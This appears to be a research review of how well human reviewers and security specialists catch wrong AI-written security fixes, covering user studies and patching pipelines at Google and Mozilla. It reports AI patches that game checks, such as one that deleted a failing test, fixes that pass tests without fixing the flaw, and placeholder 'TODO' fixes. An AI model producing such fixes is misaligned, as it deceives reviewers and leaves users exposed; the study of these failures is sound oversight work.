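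The study found the caught flaws by searching for security terms in the comments on about 405,000 review requests and reading the results. It found the missed flaws by tracing each security bug that the project had fixed back to the changes that introduced it.

| Kind of flaw | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 | 95% |
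| Wrong calculation | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Missing or wrong access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Unchecked input | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 5% |

The shares are not detection rates, because the two sets come from different searches and neither includes flaws that nobody has found. The search terms also favour flaws with a distinctive vocabulary. A comment about `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits, is easy to find. If a reviewer missed the same function and it later caused a vulnerability, the project would probably record it as a memory error instead.

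Still, the contrast between the top and bottom rows is very large. Paul and colleagues explain that reviewers tend to catch flaws visible in a few lines of code and miss those that require running the program or understanding more of it. The integer overflow in the picture program belongs in the third row, and the double free introduced by one of its patches is closest to the last row. Reviewers may therefore be better at recognising the original kind of flaw than the new one a fix creates.

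Paul and colleagues also built a statistical model of which reviews caught flaws. Reviewers who had done more reviews in the project were slightly less likely to catch one. They suggest that frequent reviewers may be tired or rushed, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach people to recognise security flaws. They counted reviews but didn't measure security knowledge, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

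Reviewers did better with files they had often reviewed before, so familiarity with the code seems to help. The odds of catching a flaw were 4.55 times higher if the change was a bug fix. People seem to read fixes more carefully, which should help when they review AI patches. A change that touched more directories was harder to review, but an AI fix often changes only a few lines in one place.

A larger study of the Chromium browser, covering 159,254 reviews, found that files were less likely to contain vulnerabilities if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews of vulnerability fixes. Files reviewed by more people were more likely to contain vulnerabilities. This fits the idea that reviewers learn from seeing vulnerabilities rather than from reviewing in general, but the files could also differ in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

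### How training could help with fixes

Training could help a reviewer recognise a known class of weakness. In the password experiment, only one person in the ordinary group noticed the logged password, and that person worked at a bank that sends out warning emails about logging such information. SQL injection was easier to spot than the negative number, even though the same kind of check would prevent both, probably because almost every security course teaches SQL injection. This knowledge can be very specific, so someone who has learned to spot SQL injection won't necessarily notice a double free.

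A second benefit would be the habit of asking what an attacker could enter. The negative number doesn't look like an attack, and no list of dangerous functions would reveal it. Reviewers who found it mostly said they routinely check user inputs. One wrote, "I always consider function inputs and outputs, especially if user-provided." In the picture program, the same habit would lead a reviewer to try a record size of 32 or to put the bad numbers in the tile table. This habit seems easier to teach than a catalogue of weaknesses, although I know of no experiment that has taught it and measured the effect on reviews.

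Training might also teach reviewers to recognise a weak repair. The MD5 example is the closest test of this, because the code does protect the passwords and a reviewer has to know that the protection is inadequate. Only 21% of people doing an ordinary review objected to it. Of the 16 who missed it despite being asked to look for security issues, seven blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. One person who had a checklist had considered MD5 a good choice. Similarly, a reviewer has to know how attackers got around similar defences to see why a list of permitted protocols was the wrong fix for the imitation Log4j2 flaw.

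AI fixes can fail in recognisable ways, such as a check placed where the program crashed, a limit copied from the proof of concept or an early return that skips necessary work. A short course could show reviewers examples of each, but they might learn to reject anything that looks similar, as the students in the patch-judging experiment did with deletions. A test of the course would therefore need to include correct fixes that resemble the bad ones, such as a sound check placed where the program crashed.

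### Time

None of these studies randomly gave some reviewers more time than others, so the evidence on time is weaker than the evidence on attention. In the password experiment, people who took longer were more likely to find the logged password, and longer interruptions made them less likely to. Time made no significant difference to finding MD5. That makes sense, because finding the logged password requires reading the error-handling code and working out what gets logged, while anyone who knows what MD5 is can spot the name. However, some reviewers may have taken longer *because* they had found something and were writing a comment.

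The Chromium OS study also found that longer reviews caught more flaws. However, it measured review length from the start of the review process to the end, including days when the change was waiting for someone. A longer review therefore doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers spent more time reading the change.

Extra time probably helps reviewers more when they know what to look for. Experiments that give everyone a short reading task may therefore understate the advantage of specialists.

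### Trust in automated repair

Before AI agents could fix vulnerabilities, researchers studied whether programmers trusted automated repairs. In *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, Alarcon and colleagues (2020) showed repairs to 51 programmers who knew C and had at least three years' experience. The programmers rated repairs as more trustworthy, and were more willing to reuse them, when they were attributed to a person rather than an automated tool. Comments at the top of the code made no significant difference.

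The study included no beginners, so it can't show whether experience changes trust. In a separate survey on automated repair, developers' experience, age and education had very few significant links with their attitudes, and even developers who liked the idea had reservations.

A person's trust in a tool is a poor indicator of how well they can detect its mistakes. Distrust, like the "security tool" label in the patch-judging experiment, only shifts a reviewer's threshold for rejecting patches. More knowledge of attacks should improve a reviewer's ability to distinguish good patches from bad ones (d′).

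Attitudes from 2020 are also a poor guide to how reviewers behave now. The programmers in that study had probably seen few useful automated repairs, while current tools often produce correct fixes. A preference for human repairs may have since weakened or reversed.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have given the same AI-written fixes to security specialists and other developers and compared their verdicts. Most studies that involve specialists use their verdicts as the correct answers. Yang and colleagues, for example, recruited four people with at least two years of experience in software security and C or C++ to score 309 AI patches from 1 to 5, based on how closely each patch's behaviour matched that of the known correct fix. A score of 3 meant that the patch was incomplete, but it counted as positive because the researchers wanted to know whether the patch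 would be a useful draft. The scores therefore measure the quality of the AI's patches, not how well the specialists detect flaws.

The closest recent study, planned by Biolo and colleagues, has a good way of identifying wrong fixes. Each task has visible tests, which participants can run any number of times, and hidden "Ghost Tests", which try other exploits after the participant submits a patch. The researchers confirmed that correct patches pass the hidden tests and that the original vulnerable code fails them. A patch that passes the visible functional tests but fails any of the security tests counts as a "fake fix".

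Each of the 60 planned participants will repair two programs with a chatbot's help and two without. This can show whether AI assistance leads to more fake fixes, but it leaves several parts of the question about specialists untested:

- Participants write patches, with or without help, and never have to accept or reject a finished one. A bad result could mean that they failed to notice a flaw in the chatbot's suggestion or that they couldn't write a better fix.
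- The participants will not be specialists, and for speed and security the study compares each person only with themselves, which cancels out differences in skill.
- There is no fixed set of correct and wrong patches that everyone judges, so the study can't produce a detection rate and a false rejection rate for each group.
- The tasks are single Python files with a 30-minute limit, which leaves out large C programs.

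Researchers could use the patches from such a study for the missing experiment, giving specialists and ordinary developers the same mixture of genuine and fake fixes, the same instructions and the same time limit. Any difference between the groups would then be much harder to attribute to attention or time. A further condition with several hours per patch could show whether specialists make better use of extra time.

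The main obstacle is probably finding enough specialists. If developers catch 40% of wrong fixes and specialists catch 60%, a study in which each person judges one wrong fix would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving each person ten or more patches would reduce that number, but less than proportionally, because one person's verdicts tend to be similar.

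## Security-aware programmers working with AI assistants

Nobody seems to have compared how specialists and ordinary developers judge the same AI fixes, so the closest evidence comes from studies in which programmers write or repair code with an AI assistant and can accept, edit or ignore its suggestions. Most of these studies score only the finished program, so their results don't show whether a programmer missed a flaw or noticed it but couldn't fix it.

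Hardly any participants were security specialists. Most were students or developers who knew the researchers would look at security, and some had taken a security course.

### Experiments with early assistants

The best-known experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used versions of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Codex continued whatever text the programmer gave it. Unlike the agents that now write security fixes, it couldn't run the program or react to a failed test. The results are therefore out of date on the quality of AI code, but they still show how people treat AI suggestions.

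In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) had 58 students write a shopping list program in C. The students had two weeks to write 11 functions that add, remove and swap items in a linked list, a chain of records in which each record holds the address of the next. A randomly chosen half got short Codex suggestions as they typed. Three researchers then marked every security-relevant bug without knowing who had used the assistant.

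Sandoval and colleagues found that students with the assistant were unlikely to produce severe bugs at a rate more than 10% above that of the others (p = 0.04 for functions that compiled, and a borderline 0.06 for those that also passed the tests). They used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment has no unacceptable side effect, and chose 10% as the largest increase they would tolerate. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), a qualitative study, describes this limit as 10% more bugs, although the assisted students had fewer severe bugs per line on average.

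The comparison also depends on the denominator. Assisted students wrote more code and finished more functions. They had 2.21 severe bugs per function that compiled, about 6% more than the 2.09 for unassisted students. Neither difference is large.

The origin of the bugs is more useful for judging fixes. The researchers traced 564 bugs in the assisted students' programs. The students had typed 63% of them, and 36% came from suggestions they had accepted, 16% unchanged and 20% after editing. These shares closely match the shares of code, since the students typed 60% of the lines, accepted 16% unchanged and edited another 18%. Edited suggestions were thus about as buggy as unchanged ones. Editing a suggestion is therefore not a sign that someone has found its flaw, though students may have edited the worst suggestions and improved them.

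A programmer who rejects an insecure suggestion hasn't necessarily noticed the flaw. Codex often suggested storing the address of an item's name instead of copying the name, which can lead to a use-after-free. Sandoval and colleagues list 24 assisted students who handed in programs with this bug. By my count from their table, these students saw 230 suggestions that contained it and accepted 53. Counting each rejection as a detection would give a detection rate of 77%, even though all 24 handed in the bug. One student saw it 69 times, accepted it five times and handed in four copies. Students could reject a suggestion just by continuing to type, which people do for many reasons.

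The researchers recruited some students from a course on application security, but the questionnaire covered experience with C and data structures, not security. The study therefore can't show whether the security students left fewer bugs in their code. In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) looks back on the experiment and warns that "no worse than control" doesn't mean safe, since both groups wrote many bugs. A high error rate in both groups can also hide a difference between them.

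Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, gave 25 people two problems in C, one to solve with GitHub's assistant Copilot and one without. All but two participants were students, and the researchers deliberately didn't select for security experience. The easier problem was to write a sign-in function, and the harder one was to process a file of transactions. Two people checked each solution for 11 or 12 kinds of weakness, and its score was the percentage of these that it avoided.

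On the easier problem, the median score was the same with and without Copilot. On the harder one, the average was 57 with Copilot and 50 without, a difference of less than one weakness out of twelve. Only 18 people produced a working solution to that problem, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Asare and colleagues suggest that people under pressure settle for any solution that works, while Copilot's suggestions stay the same. Participants accepted 84% of suggestions and edited about a fifth of those, editing less on the harder problem. The study measures how much Copilot helped and provides little evidence on whether participants noticed its mistakes.

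Perry, Srivastava and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022). They gave 47 people, mostly students, two hours to complete five short security-related tasks. Thirty-three participants could use Codex in a separate window and paste its answers into their code, while the other 14 could use only the web.

| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
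|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

The assisted group did worse on every task except the one in C. On every task, they also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs.

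The folder task is the closest to reviewing a fix. One participant got a function from Codex that opened any file, noticed that it lacked the folder restriction and asked for it. Codex added a check that the path starts with `/safedir`. The participant accepted this partial fix, although a path such as `/safedir/../secret` passes the check and leads outside the folder. The developers of plexus-utils made a similar mistake in 2016.

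### Why the early results differ

| | Sandoval and colleagues | Asare and colleagues | Perry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One program in C | Two functions in C | Five short tasks, four of them in Python or JavaScript |
| Time | Two weeks | One hour per problem | Two hours in total |
| How the AI helped | Short completions | Completions from Copilot | Answers on request, often pasted |
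| Measure | Severe bugs per line | Share of listed weaknesses avoided | Secure, partly secure or insecure |
| Result | No more than 10% worse | No clear difference | Worse on four of five tasks |

The results probably differ mainly because the tasks did. In Perry and colleagues' study, security often depended on one decision, such as which library or encryption method to use. Codex tended to suggest an option that worked but was unsafe, and participants who pasted it added the flaw to their code. Those without the assistant were more likely to read documentation, some of which warns against the unsafe libraries. In the shopping list task, by contrast, most severe bugs came from checks that students forgot with or without help. Perry and colleagues' C task fits this explanation because it was the only one of their tasks where the assistant did no clear harm.

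Perry and colleagues' participants fared worse than Sandoval and colleagues' even though they used the more capable version of Codex, so the strength of the model probably isn't the reason. The form of the help may matter more. Sandoval and colleagues limited each suggestion to about 250 characters, which a student can read in a few seconds. A whole function leaves more to check and takes less effort to accept.

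Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance. Perry and colleagues' control group had 14 people, so one person's answer moves a percentage by seven points. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds and the number of tests, the researchers found no significant effect of the assistant on any single task. Across all tasks, having the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, though the plausible range runs from a quarter of the odds to no effect.

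### Whether security training helped

Perry and colleagues also asked participants whether they had taken a security class. Across all tasks, those who had were more likely to give a secure answer, with about 1.9 times the odds (plausible range 1.0 to 3.6). The benefit of a class was about as large as the harm from the assistant. However, the analysis seems to count each person's five answers as separate evidence, which would make the range too narrow. It also combines people with and without the assistant, so it doesn't show that a class helped anyone judge AI code.

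A second comparison comes closer, because it shows how often people with and without security experience copied Codex's output straight into their answer:

| Task | Copied by people without security experience | Copied by people with it |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Signing | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Folder restriction | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Database | 25.3% | 6.7% |
| Number to text in C | 0% | 0% |

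People with security experience copied far less than the others on the encryption and database tasks, and about as much on the rest. Any introductory course covers the likely mistakes in those two tasks, which are using a weak cipher and allowing SQL injection. The usual mistake in the signing task was more obscure, a poor source of random numbers inside a library. This pattern agrees with the experiments on reviewers' security knowledge, in which people recognised the flaws they had been taught.

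Still, copying less AI code doesn't show that experienced people are better at detecting insecure code, because Perry and colleagues don't report whether the outputs they declined were the insecure ones. Someone who distrusts all AI code would also copy less. Similarly, the "security tool" label in the patch-judging experiment changed which patches students adopted without making them better judges.

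A larger, newer experiment found no benefit from security experience. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 freelance developers through Upwork to build part of a small website in Python, with registration, login and a list of links for each user. One group used the free version of Google's Gemini assistant, one used the paid version and one used no AI. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security and gave each working program one point for each of five common flaws it avoided.

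| Average score out of 5 (number of people) | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security experience | 1.80 (20) | 2.12 (17) | 2.68 (19) |
| Some security experience | 1.81 (27) | 2.04 (24) | 2.00 (31) |

Without AI, developers with and without security experience did equally well. With paid Gemini, those without security experience did better. Jost and colleagues suggest that they may have relied more on Gemini or asked it more pointed questions about security. One of them said they trusted the code because they didn't know enough to tell whether it was insecure. If Gemini's code was usually more secure than what these developers would have written themselves, trusting it was a good policy, and the experienced developers may have lost points by overruling it, which would be equivalent to rejecting correct fixes.

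I wouldn't give this difference much weight. It appears in only one of three groups of modest size, and security experience had no significant effect across the whole study. The label is also very broad, covering anyone who had taken a course, implemented a security feature or worked on security in their spare time. Only ten of the 159 had worked for a security company, and three had a degree in the subject. General programming experience weakly predicted better scores. Eleven of the developers who used Gemini said that their experience helped them check its output, but the study looked only at the finished code, so we can't tell what they caught.

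Gemini helped with some security weaknesses more than others. About 40% of the programs written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those written with it. But in all three groups, more than 90% of programs lacked protection against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to a site where the visitor is logged in. A website works normally without that protection, so its absence is easy to miss.

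### Professionals and newer assistants

Missing protections were also the main problem in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 44 professional developers for two Java tasks: opening an encrypted connection to a server, and getting a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox. Each developer did one task with Copilot, which by then ran on GPT-4o, and the other without AI. All knew that the researchers would assess security.

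Copilot helped developers a great deal in getting their code to work. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 succeeded with it and 10 of 22 without it. But no program in either group was fully secure. For example, none of the encrypted connections included a check that the server's certificate belonged to the right server, so an attacker could present a valid certificate for a different site.

Afterwards, the developers rated their agreement with the statement that they had solved each task securely. None of the programs was secure, but the developers disagreed with the statement in 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The 7% rate with Copilot is the closest any of these studies comes to a detection rate for flawed programs made with AI.

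The study is roughly equivalent to specialists reviewing AI fixes. People are probably more generous towards their own work than towards a stranger's patch, and the researchers counted a neutral answer as not noticing a problem. Their standard was strict, since a program failed if it had any one of the nine kinds of misuse they found. None of the programs were secure, so the study can't show how often the developers would have doubted a secure one.

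Only two of the 44 participants deliberately raised security with Copilot, and both rated their knowledge of the relevant security protocol as high or very high. One asked for a security review of finished code and got sensible recommendations, but stopped without following them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code in its first answer accepted any certificate, though Copilot warned that this part should be replaced before real use. When the developer asked it to check again, Copilot corrected the flaw. Two people are too few to show that specialists behave this way, but the second case shows that asking the assistant to recheck its work can help.

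To test what such a request would have done for everyone, Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 of the chats and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption versions and 42% of the missing server checks. It gave some advice on the Gmail task but didn't mention several of the flaws. Bappy and colleagues observed 15 engineers and similarly found that the assistants produced working code but left out security measures unless someone asked for them.

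Two other experiments gave people bad suggestions on purpose, so they are closer to a test of reviewing. In one, cited by Biolo and colleagues, Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT rigged to recommend MD5 for passwords. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts stopped people from relying on it too much. In the other, cited by Jost and colleagues, 30 professionals worked with coding tools, and those using a tool that the researchers had poisoned were more likely to write insecure code. Experiments like these could measure a detection rate, because the researchers know which suggestions are bad.

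Nobody seems to have repeated any of these experiments with a current coding agent. The closest evidence is observational and comes from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents. A scanner found vulnerabilities in "vibe-coded" changes, which people leave almost entirely to the agent, at about 3.8 times the rate for changes people wrote alone and 3.2 times the rate for changes people and agents wrote together.

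That pattern would fit the idea that human involvement catches flaws, but people choose what to leave to an agent, and they may mostly leave it throwaway projects where security matters little. The scanner also recognises only known patterns, so it would miss a partial fix like the plexus-utils one unless someone had written a rule for it. According to the same study, agents rarely signal uncertainty, so users get no hint about where to look.

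### Professionals judging fixes to their own code

The studies so far mainly concern new code. Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap*, instead asked people about security fixes. They built a code editor add-on that searches for vulnerabilities and uses GPT-4 to propose fixes, and watched 17 Microsoft developers use it on their own projects. The developers had a median of 11 years' experience, and more than half had expertise in building tools that search code for faults, so they probably knew more about security than most developers.

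They gave a verdict on 24 fixes. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Verdict | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Useful, without significant problems | 6 (25%) |
| Didn't suit the project's own code or style | 5 (21%) |
| Didn't address the underlying vulnerability | 5 (21%) |
| The tool inserted the code incorrectly | 4 (17%) |
| Stopped the problem but broke something else | 2 (8%) |
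| Only a placeholder with instructions | 2 (8%) |

In seven cases, the developers objected that the fix didn't work or did damage. Graders found the same kinds of error in later AI patches. The developers knew the code, and they spotted these errors in sessions where they spent about 28 minutes with the tool. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that experienced people can recognise a wrong fix.

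The study by Steenhoek and colleagues doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody checked the developers' verdicts. Two examples in the paper suggest that someone should have. In one, the tool warned that a room number from a web request could carry an SQL or script injection, and its fix removed script tags from the input. The developer rejected the fix because checking that the value is a number would be simpler and easier to maintain. Steenhoek and colleagues count the fix as one that didn't suit the project. The developer was right to reject it, but the recorded reason misses the more serious flaw, which is that the fix doesn't prevent SQL injection, since an attack on a database needs no script tags.

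The other example is a fix that they present as a success. The program opened any web address it received. The fix allows only addresses on a list that the developer has to fill in. According to the paper, the list should contain approved domains. But the printed code compares the whole address with each entry, so an entry for `example.com` would block `https://example.com/help`. They anonymised the code for the paper, so the original may have differed. As printed, the fix closes the hole but breaks most legitimate links, which a developer would discover only by running it.

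The tool was also weak by current standards. It made a single attempt, looked at one function at a time and ran no tests. It correctly fixed three of 24 known vulnerabilities in Java programs. Several of its failures, such as code pasted in the wrong place, would fail an agent's automatic checks. The 75% rejection rate mostly reflects how poor the fixes were, and today's agents remove obvious faults before reviewers see the fixes.

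The developers' knowledge of their own programs also helped them recognise false warnings. In one case the tool flagged an address that outsiders might control, but the developer knew it came from an internal database, which an outside specialist reviewing the fix would have had to ask about.

### Fixes scored by hidden security tests

The experiment planned by Biolo and colleagues would avoid the problem of unchecked verdicts by running hidden security tests on every patch. Participants would never see the results. For the picture program, the palette with 32-byte records and the doctored tile table could serve as hidden tests, and together they would expose all three wrong patches.

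This measure applies the same standard to every patch. It doesn't depend on a grader who may be tired or on comparing the patch with an official fix that may be wrong. Once someone has written the tests, checking each patch takes almost no work, whereas the manual review for *Lost at C* took 66 person-hours for 63 programs.

The measure can miss two kinds of faulty patch. A patch that resists every attack in the hidden set may still fail against one the researchers didn't think of, as they acknowledge. The hidden tests also check only security, so a patch that rejects harmless input counts as a success if it passes the visible functional tests. The measure would therefore miss many fixes with changed behaviour, the largest group of errors in Team Atlanta's review.

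A patch that fails a visible security test also counts as a "fake fix", so a participant who runs out of ideas and submits such a patch has produced a fake fix without being fooled. The patches most relevant to whether people notice wrong fixes are those that pass every visible test and fail only the hidden ones.

In the pilot, eight PhD students each repaired two programs by hand and two with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They had 20 minutes per program.

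| 16 submissions each | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the functional tests | 9 | 8 |
| Passed the functional and all security tests | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |

The researchers had predicted more fake fixes with AI, and the pilot results suggest the opposite. But there were only two fake fixes, both made without AI, and both would fall in the same group about half the time even if AI made no difference. The participants' comments are more worrying than these counts. Participants said they understood little about the databases and vulnerabilities involved, relied on the assistant and hardly verified its output. All eight of their working AI patches were secure, so their trust did no harm this time, but the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed an insecure one.

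The June 2026 paper reports only this pilot and the plan for the main study with 60 freelancers. The planned analysis could mislead because it compares fake fixes as a share of all submissions, including those that don't work. If AI helps more people get a working patch, as Copilot did on the Gmail task, the number of fake fixes could rise simply because there are more working patches. Suppose 10 of 20 patches written by hand work and two of those are fake, while with AI all 20 work and four are fake. The share of fake fixes among all submissions doubles from 10% to 20%, but dividing by the number of working patches gives 20% in both cases.

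The main study will also let participants choose between GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, all small models used through a chat window. The researchers chose these models because they are free and easy to use, and because they want to study how people work with an assistant, not how good the model is. Unlike a reviewer who receives a finished patch from an agent, participants have to select code to paste into the chat and copy the answer back, and they may learn something about the program as they do.

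## Specialist review in company patching pipelines

At companies that fix vulnerabilities in large numbers, an AI system writes a finished patch instead of assisting a programmer, automatic checks discard the obvious failures, and people accept or reject the rest. Several companies have published figures from such pipelines, but almost all the figures count acceptances, and nobody outside the companies seems to have checked whether the accepted patches were correct. Using these figures to estimate how often reviewers catch bad patches therefore requires extra assumptions.

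### Google's pipeline in 2024

The most complete account comes from Nowakowski and Keller (2024), in *AI-powered patching*. Their pipeline fixed errors that sanitizers had found in C, C++, Java and Go code already in Google's codebase. It worked in five steps:

1. A service ran the tests with sanitizers switched on and recorded every error.
2. It reproduced each error, and a small model trained on thousands of past bugs picked the file most likely to need the change.
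3. A language model received that file and the error and wrote a fix. The best results came from a version of Gemini trained partly on several thousand earlier sanitizer fixes.
4. The pipeline applied the fix and ran the tests and sanitizers again. Each model got a few attempts before the next one took over.
5. People reviewed the fixes that passed.

The pipeline fixed 15% of the errors. Google's first attempts, with less specialised models, had managed about 5%.

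People reviewed the fixes in two rounds. In the first, the team behind the pipeline rejected about 10 to 20% of them for not fixing the problem or for making the code worse. The rest went to the *code owners*, the developers responsible for that part of the codebase, who accepted about 95% without discussion. That rate is higher than for changes written by people, which often draw questions and comments.

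Every fix in the first round had passed the tests, yet some did nothing useful. Data races may account for part of this. In a data race, two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time, and the result depends on which gets there first. The error appears only with certain timing, so a useless fix can pass the tests by chance. Data races were the error type the pipeline fixed second most successfully.

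Nowakowski and Keller offer two explanations for the 95%. The first round may have filtered out enough bad fixes to leave little to object to, or the code owners may have trusted the fixes more because a machine wrote them. They recommend telling developers what kinds of mistakes language models make and asking them to judge the suggestions rigorously.

The acceptance rate can't show which explanation is right. If five of 100 fixes are wrong and the code owners reject exactly those five, the 95 they accept are all correct. If 30 are wrong and the owners reject five at random, they also accept 95, but about 28 of those are wrong.

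The comparison with human changes is also loose. The pipeline did best at fixing uninitialized variables, and those fixes leave reviewers little to discuss, while human changes include new features. Reviewers also have no author to ask about a machine-generated patch.

Nowakowski and Keller give three examples of bad fixes:

- One "fixed" the code by deleting the test that was failing.
- One removed a data race by making the code run one step at a time, with a comment explaining that it "cannot run in parallel because it causes a data race".
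- Some models wrote provisional fixes marked "TODO", a habit they can pick up from human code in the training data.

A developer with no security training could spot all three by reading the patch, so the examples aren't evidence that Google's reviewers would have caught a partial fix like the overflow check in the palette loader. Nowakowski and Keller also don't describe the reviewers' training. Code owners know their code well but may not know much about attacks.

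### How many wrong fixes must have got through

Google's two rejection rates do limit how good the review can have been, if one assumes how many of the incoming fixes were wrong. Call that share *w*. The first round rejects a share *r* of all fixes, and the second rejects a share *q* of what remains, which is *q*(1 − *r*) of the original total. In the best case for the reviewers, every fix they rejected was a wrong one. The share of all fixes that were wrong and accepted is then at least

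*w* − *r* − *q*(1 − *r*)

If 30 of 100 fixes are wrong (*w* = 0.30) and the first round rejects 15 (*r* = 0.15), 85 remain. The code owners reject 5% of those (*q* = 0.05), or about four. Even if all 19 rejected fixes were wrong, at least 11 wrong fixes would remain among the 81 accepted, or about 13%. The two rounds together therefore have a detection rate of at most 64%.

If reviewers had rejected only correct fixes, all 30 wrong ones would be among the 81 accepted, making 37% of accepted fixes wrong. Rejecting at random would have left 30% wrong. Google's figures are compatible with any share from 13% to 37%, so the reviewers may have been good at spotting wrong fixes, no better than chance, or more likely to reject correct fixes than wrong ones.

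The assumed *w* matters a great deal, because Google hasn't published it. The value of 30% is the middle of the range that Team Atlanta found for coding agents two years later. Google's models in 2024 were weaker, which would make *w* higher, but many of its bugs were probably easier, which would make it lower. This table gives the smallest possible share of wrong fixes among those accepted, with *q* kept at 5%:

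| Wrong fixes entering review (*w*) | First round rejects 10% | First round rejects 15% | First round rejects 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| 30% | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| 40% | 30% | 26% | 21% |

An entry of zero means the bound is uninformative, because the reviewers rejected enough fixes that they could have caught every wrong one. With a first round of 15%, this happens whenever *w* is below about 19%.

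The true share is probably above the bound, whatever the value of *w*. Some fixes failed the first round because of poor code quality, and a few of those may have been correct. The code owners may also have accepted some of the remaining 5% after discussion.

### CodeMender, OSS-Fuzz and Chrome

In *Introducing CodeMender*, Popa and Flynn (2025) announced in October that open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes from the agent in its first six months. CodeMender has far more tools than the 2024 pipeline, including a debugger, fuzzers and tools that compare a program's behaviour before and after a change. In one example, the crash report showed a write past the end of a block of memory, but the fault was in how the program kept track of nested XML elements. The final patch changed only a few lines, so a reviewer would have had to trace the crash back to that fault to know that they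 were the right ones.

A language model then checks each patch for differences between the old and new code that might break something. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) describes such models as "automated peer reviewers" that work before a final human sign-off. At the time, human researchers reviewed every patch before Google submitted it to a project.

Each of the 72 fixes had therefore passed automatic checks and review by Google's researchers and the project's maintainers. Popa and Flynn don't report how many patches either group rejected, so readers can't calculate an acceptance rate or the *r* and *q* that the bound above requires.

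CodeMender also writes the patches that OSS-Fuzz now attaches to its reports. According to Kilian and Ingram, the pipeline confirms in an isolated environment that each fix passes tests before Google sends it. In the studies described earlier, 20% to 40% of test-passing fixes were wrong. Google engineers also review each patch, but Kilian and Ingram call this a temporary measure for the beta phase.

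If Google drops that review, the first person to look at the patch will be a maintainer, often one who has no security training and already receives too many AI submissions. Google checks whether a project restricts AI code and, if so, sends it no patches. Any project can also opt out. Google presumably knows how often its engineers reject CodeMender patches, and a low rate might tempt it to end the review. But as with the 95%, a low rate could mean either good patches or inattentive reviewers.

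Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a patching pipeline for Chrome in which one agent writes several candidate fixes and a critic agent chooses among them. The two agents revise the code in a loop, other agents write tests, and then a developer reviews the result. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined, and language models now draft fixes for most vulnerabilities. The post doesn't give the share of drafts that developers reject or later revert.

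Team Atlanta found that a better patch tends to stand out beside worse ones, so developers who see only the critic's choice lose a useful comparison. Showing them the rejected candidates too would take almost no extra effort.

Careful review would also be feasible at this scale. The experts who checked patches from the AI Cyber Challenge took about 45 minutes per vulnerability. At that pace, 1,072 fixes would take about 800 hours, or 20 person-weeks, which is little for a company of Google's size. Reviewers without the organisers' data would need longer, but even four times as long would be manageable. Volunteers who maintain a library in their evenings have much less time for review.

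Review time also determines how much a pipeline saves. 1Password reports that generating and validating one patch costs an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8, excluding the work of confirming that the patch fixes the vulnerability. Nowakowski and Keller estimate that an engineer would have needed an average of two hours to write each of their fixes, compared with seconds for the model. A 45-minute review would preserve more than half of that saving. But if judging a complex fix takes as much understanding as writing it, as 1Password argues, a proper review uses up most of the saving. Quick reviews save companies the most, but a quick reviewer is unlikely to have worked out the root cause.

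### When an engineer writes the patch

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month during 2025, according to its report *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). An Anthropic model had found most of them, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Mozilla's Firefox team asks an AI model to draft a patch for each bug, but it usually can't deploy the draft directly. Instead, an engineer uses the draft as a template for a new patch, which a second engineer reviews. "We have not found it to be automatable," Mozilla's Brian Grinstead says in TechCrunch's *How Anthropic’s Mythos has rewritten Firefox’s approach to cybersecurity*. Mozilla's *Firefox AI Coding Policy* warns that AI tools make it easy to produce code "that looks right without being right" and holds the person who submits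 the code responsible for it.

This arrangement makes it harder to approve a fix without understanding it, since somebody has to write one. But an engineer who reads the draft first may adopt its mistaken explanation of the root cause, and the second engineer then sees a patch by a trusted colleague. Mozilla doesn't report why the drafts were unusable. "Can't be deployed directly" covers both drafts that ignore the project's conventions and drafts that leave the vulnerability open. The interview dates from May 2026, and newer models may have changed the practice.

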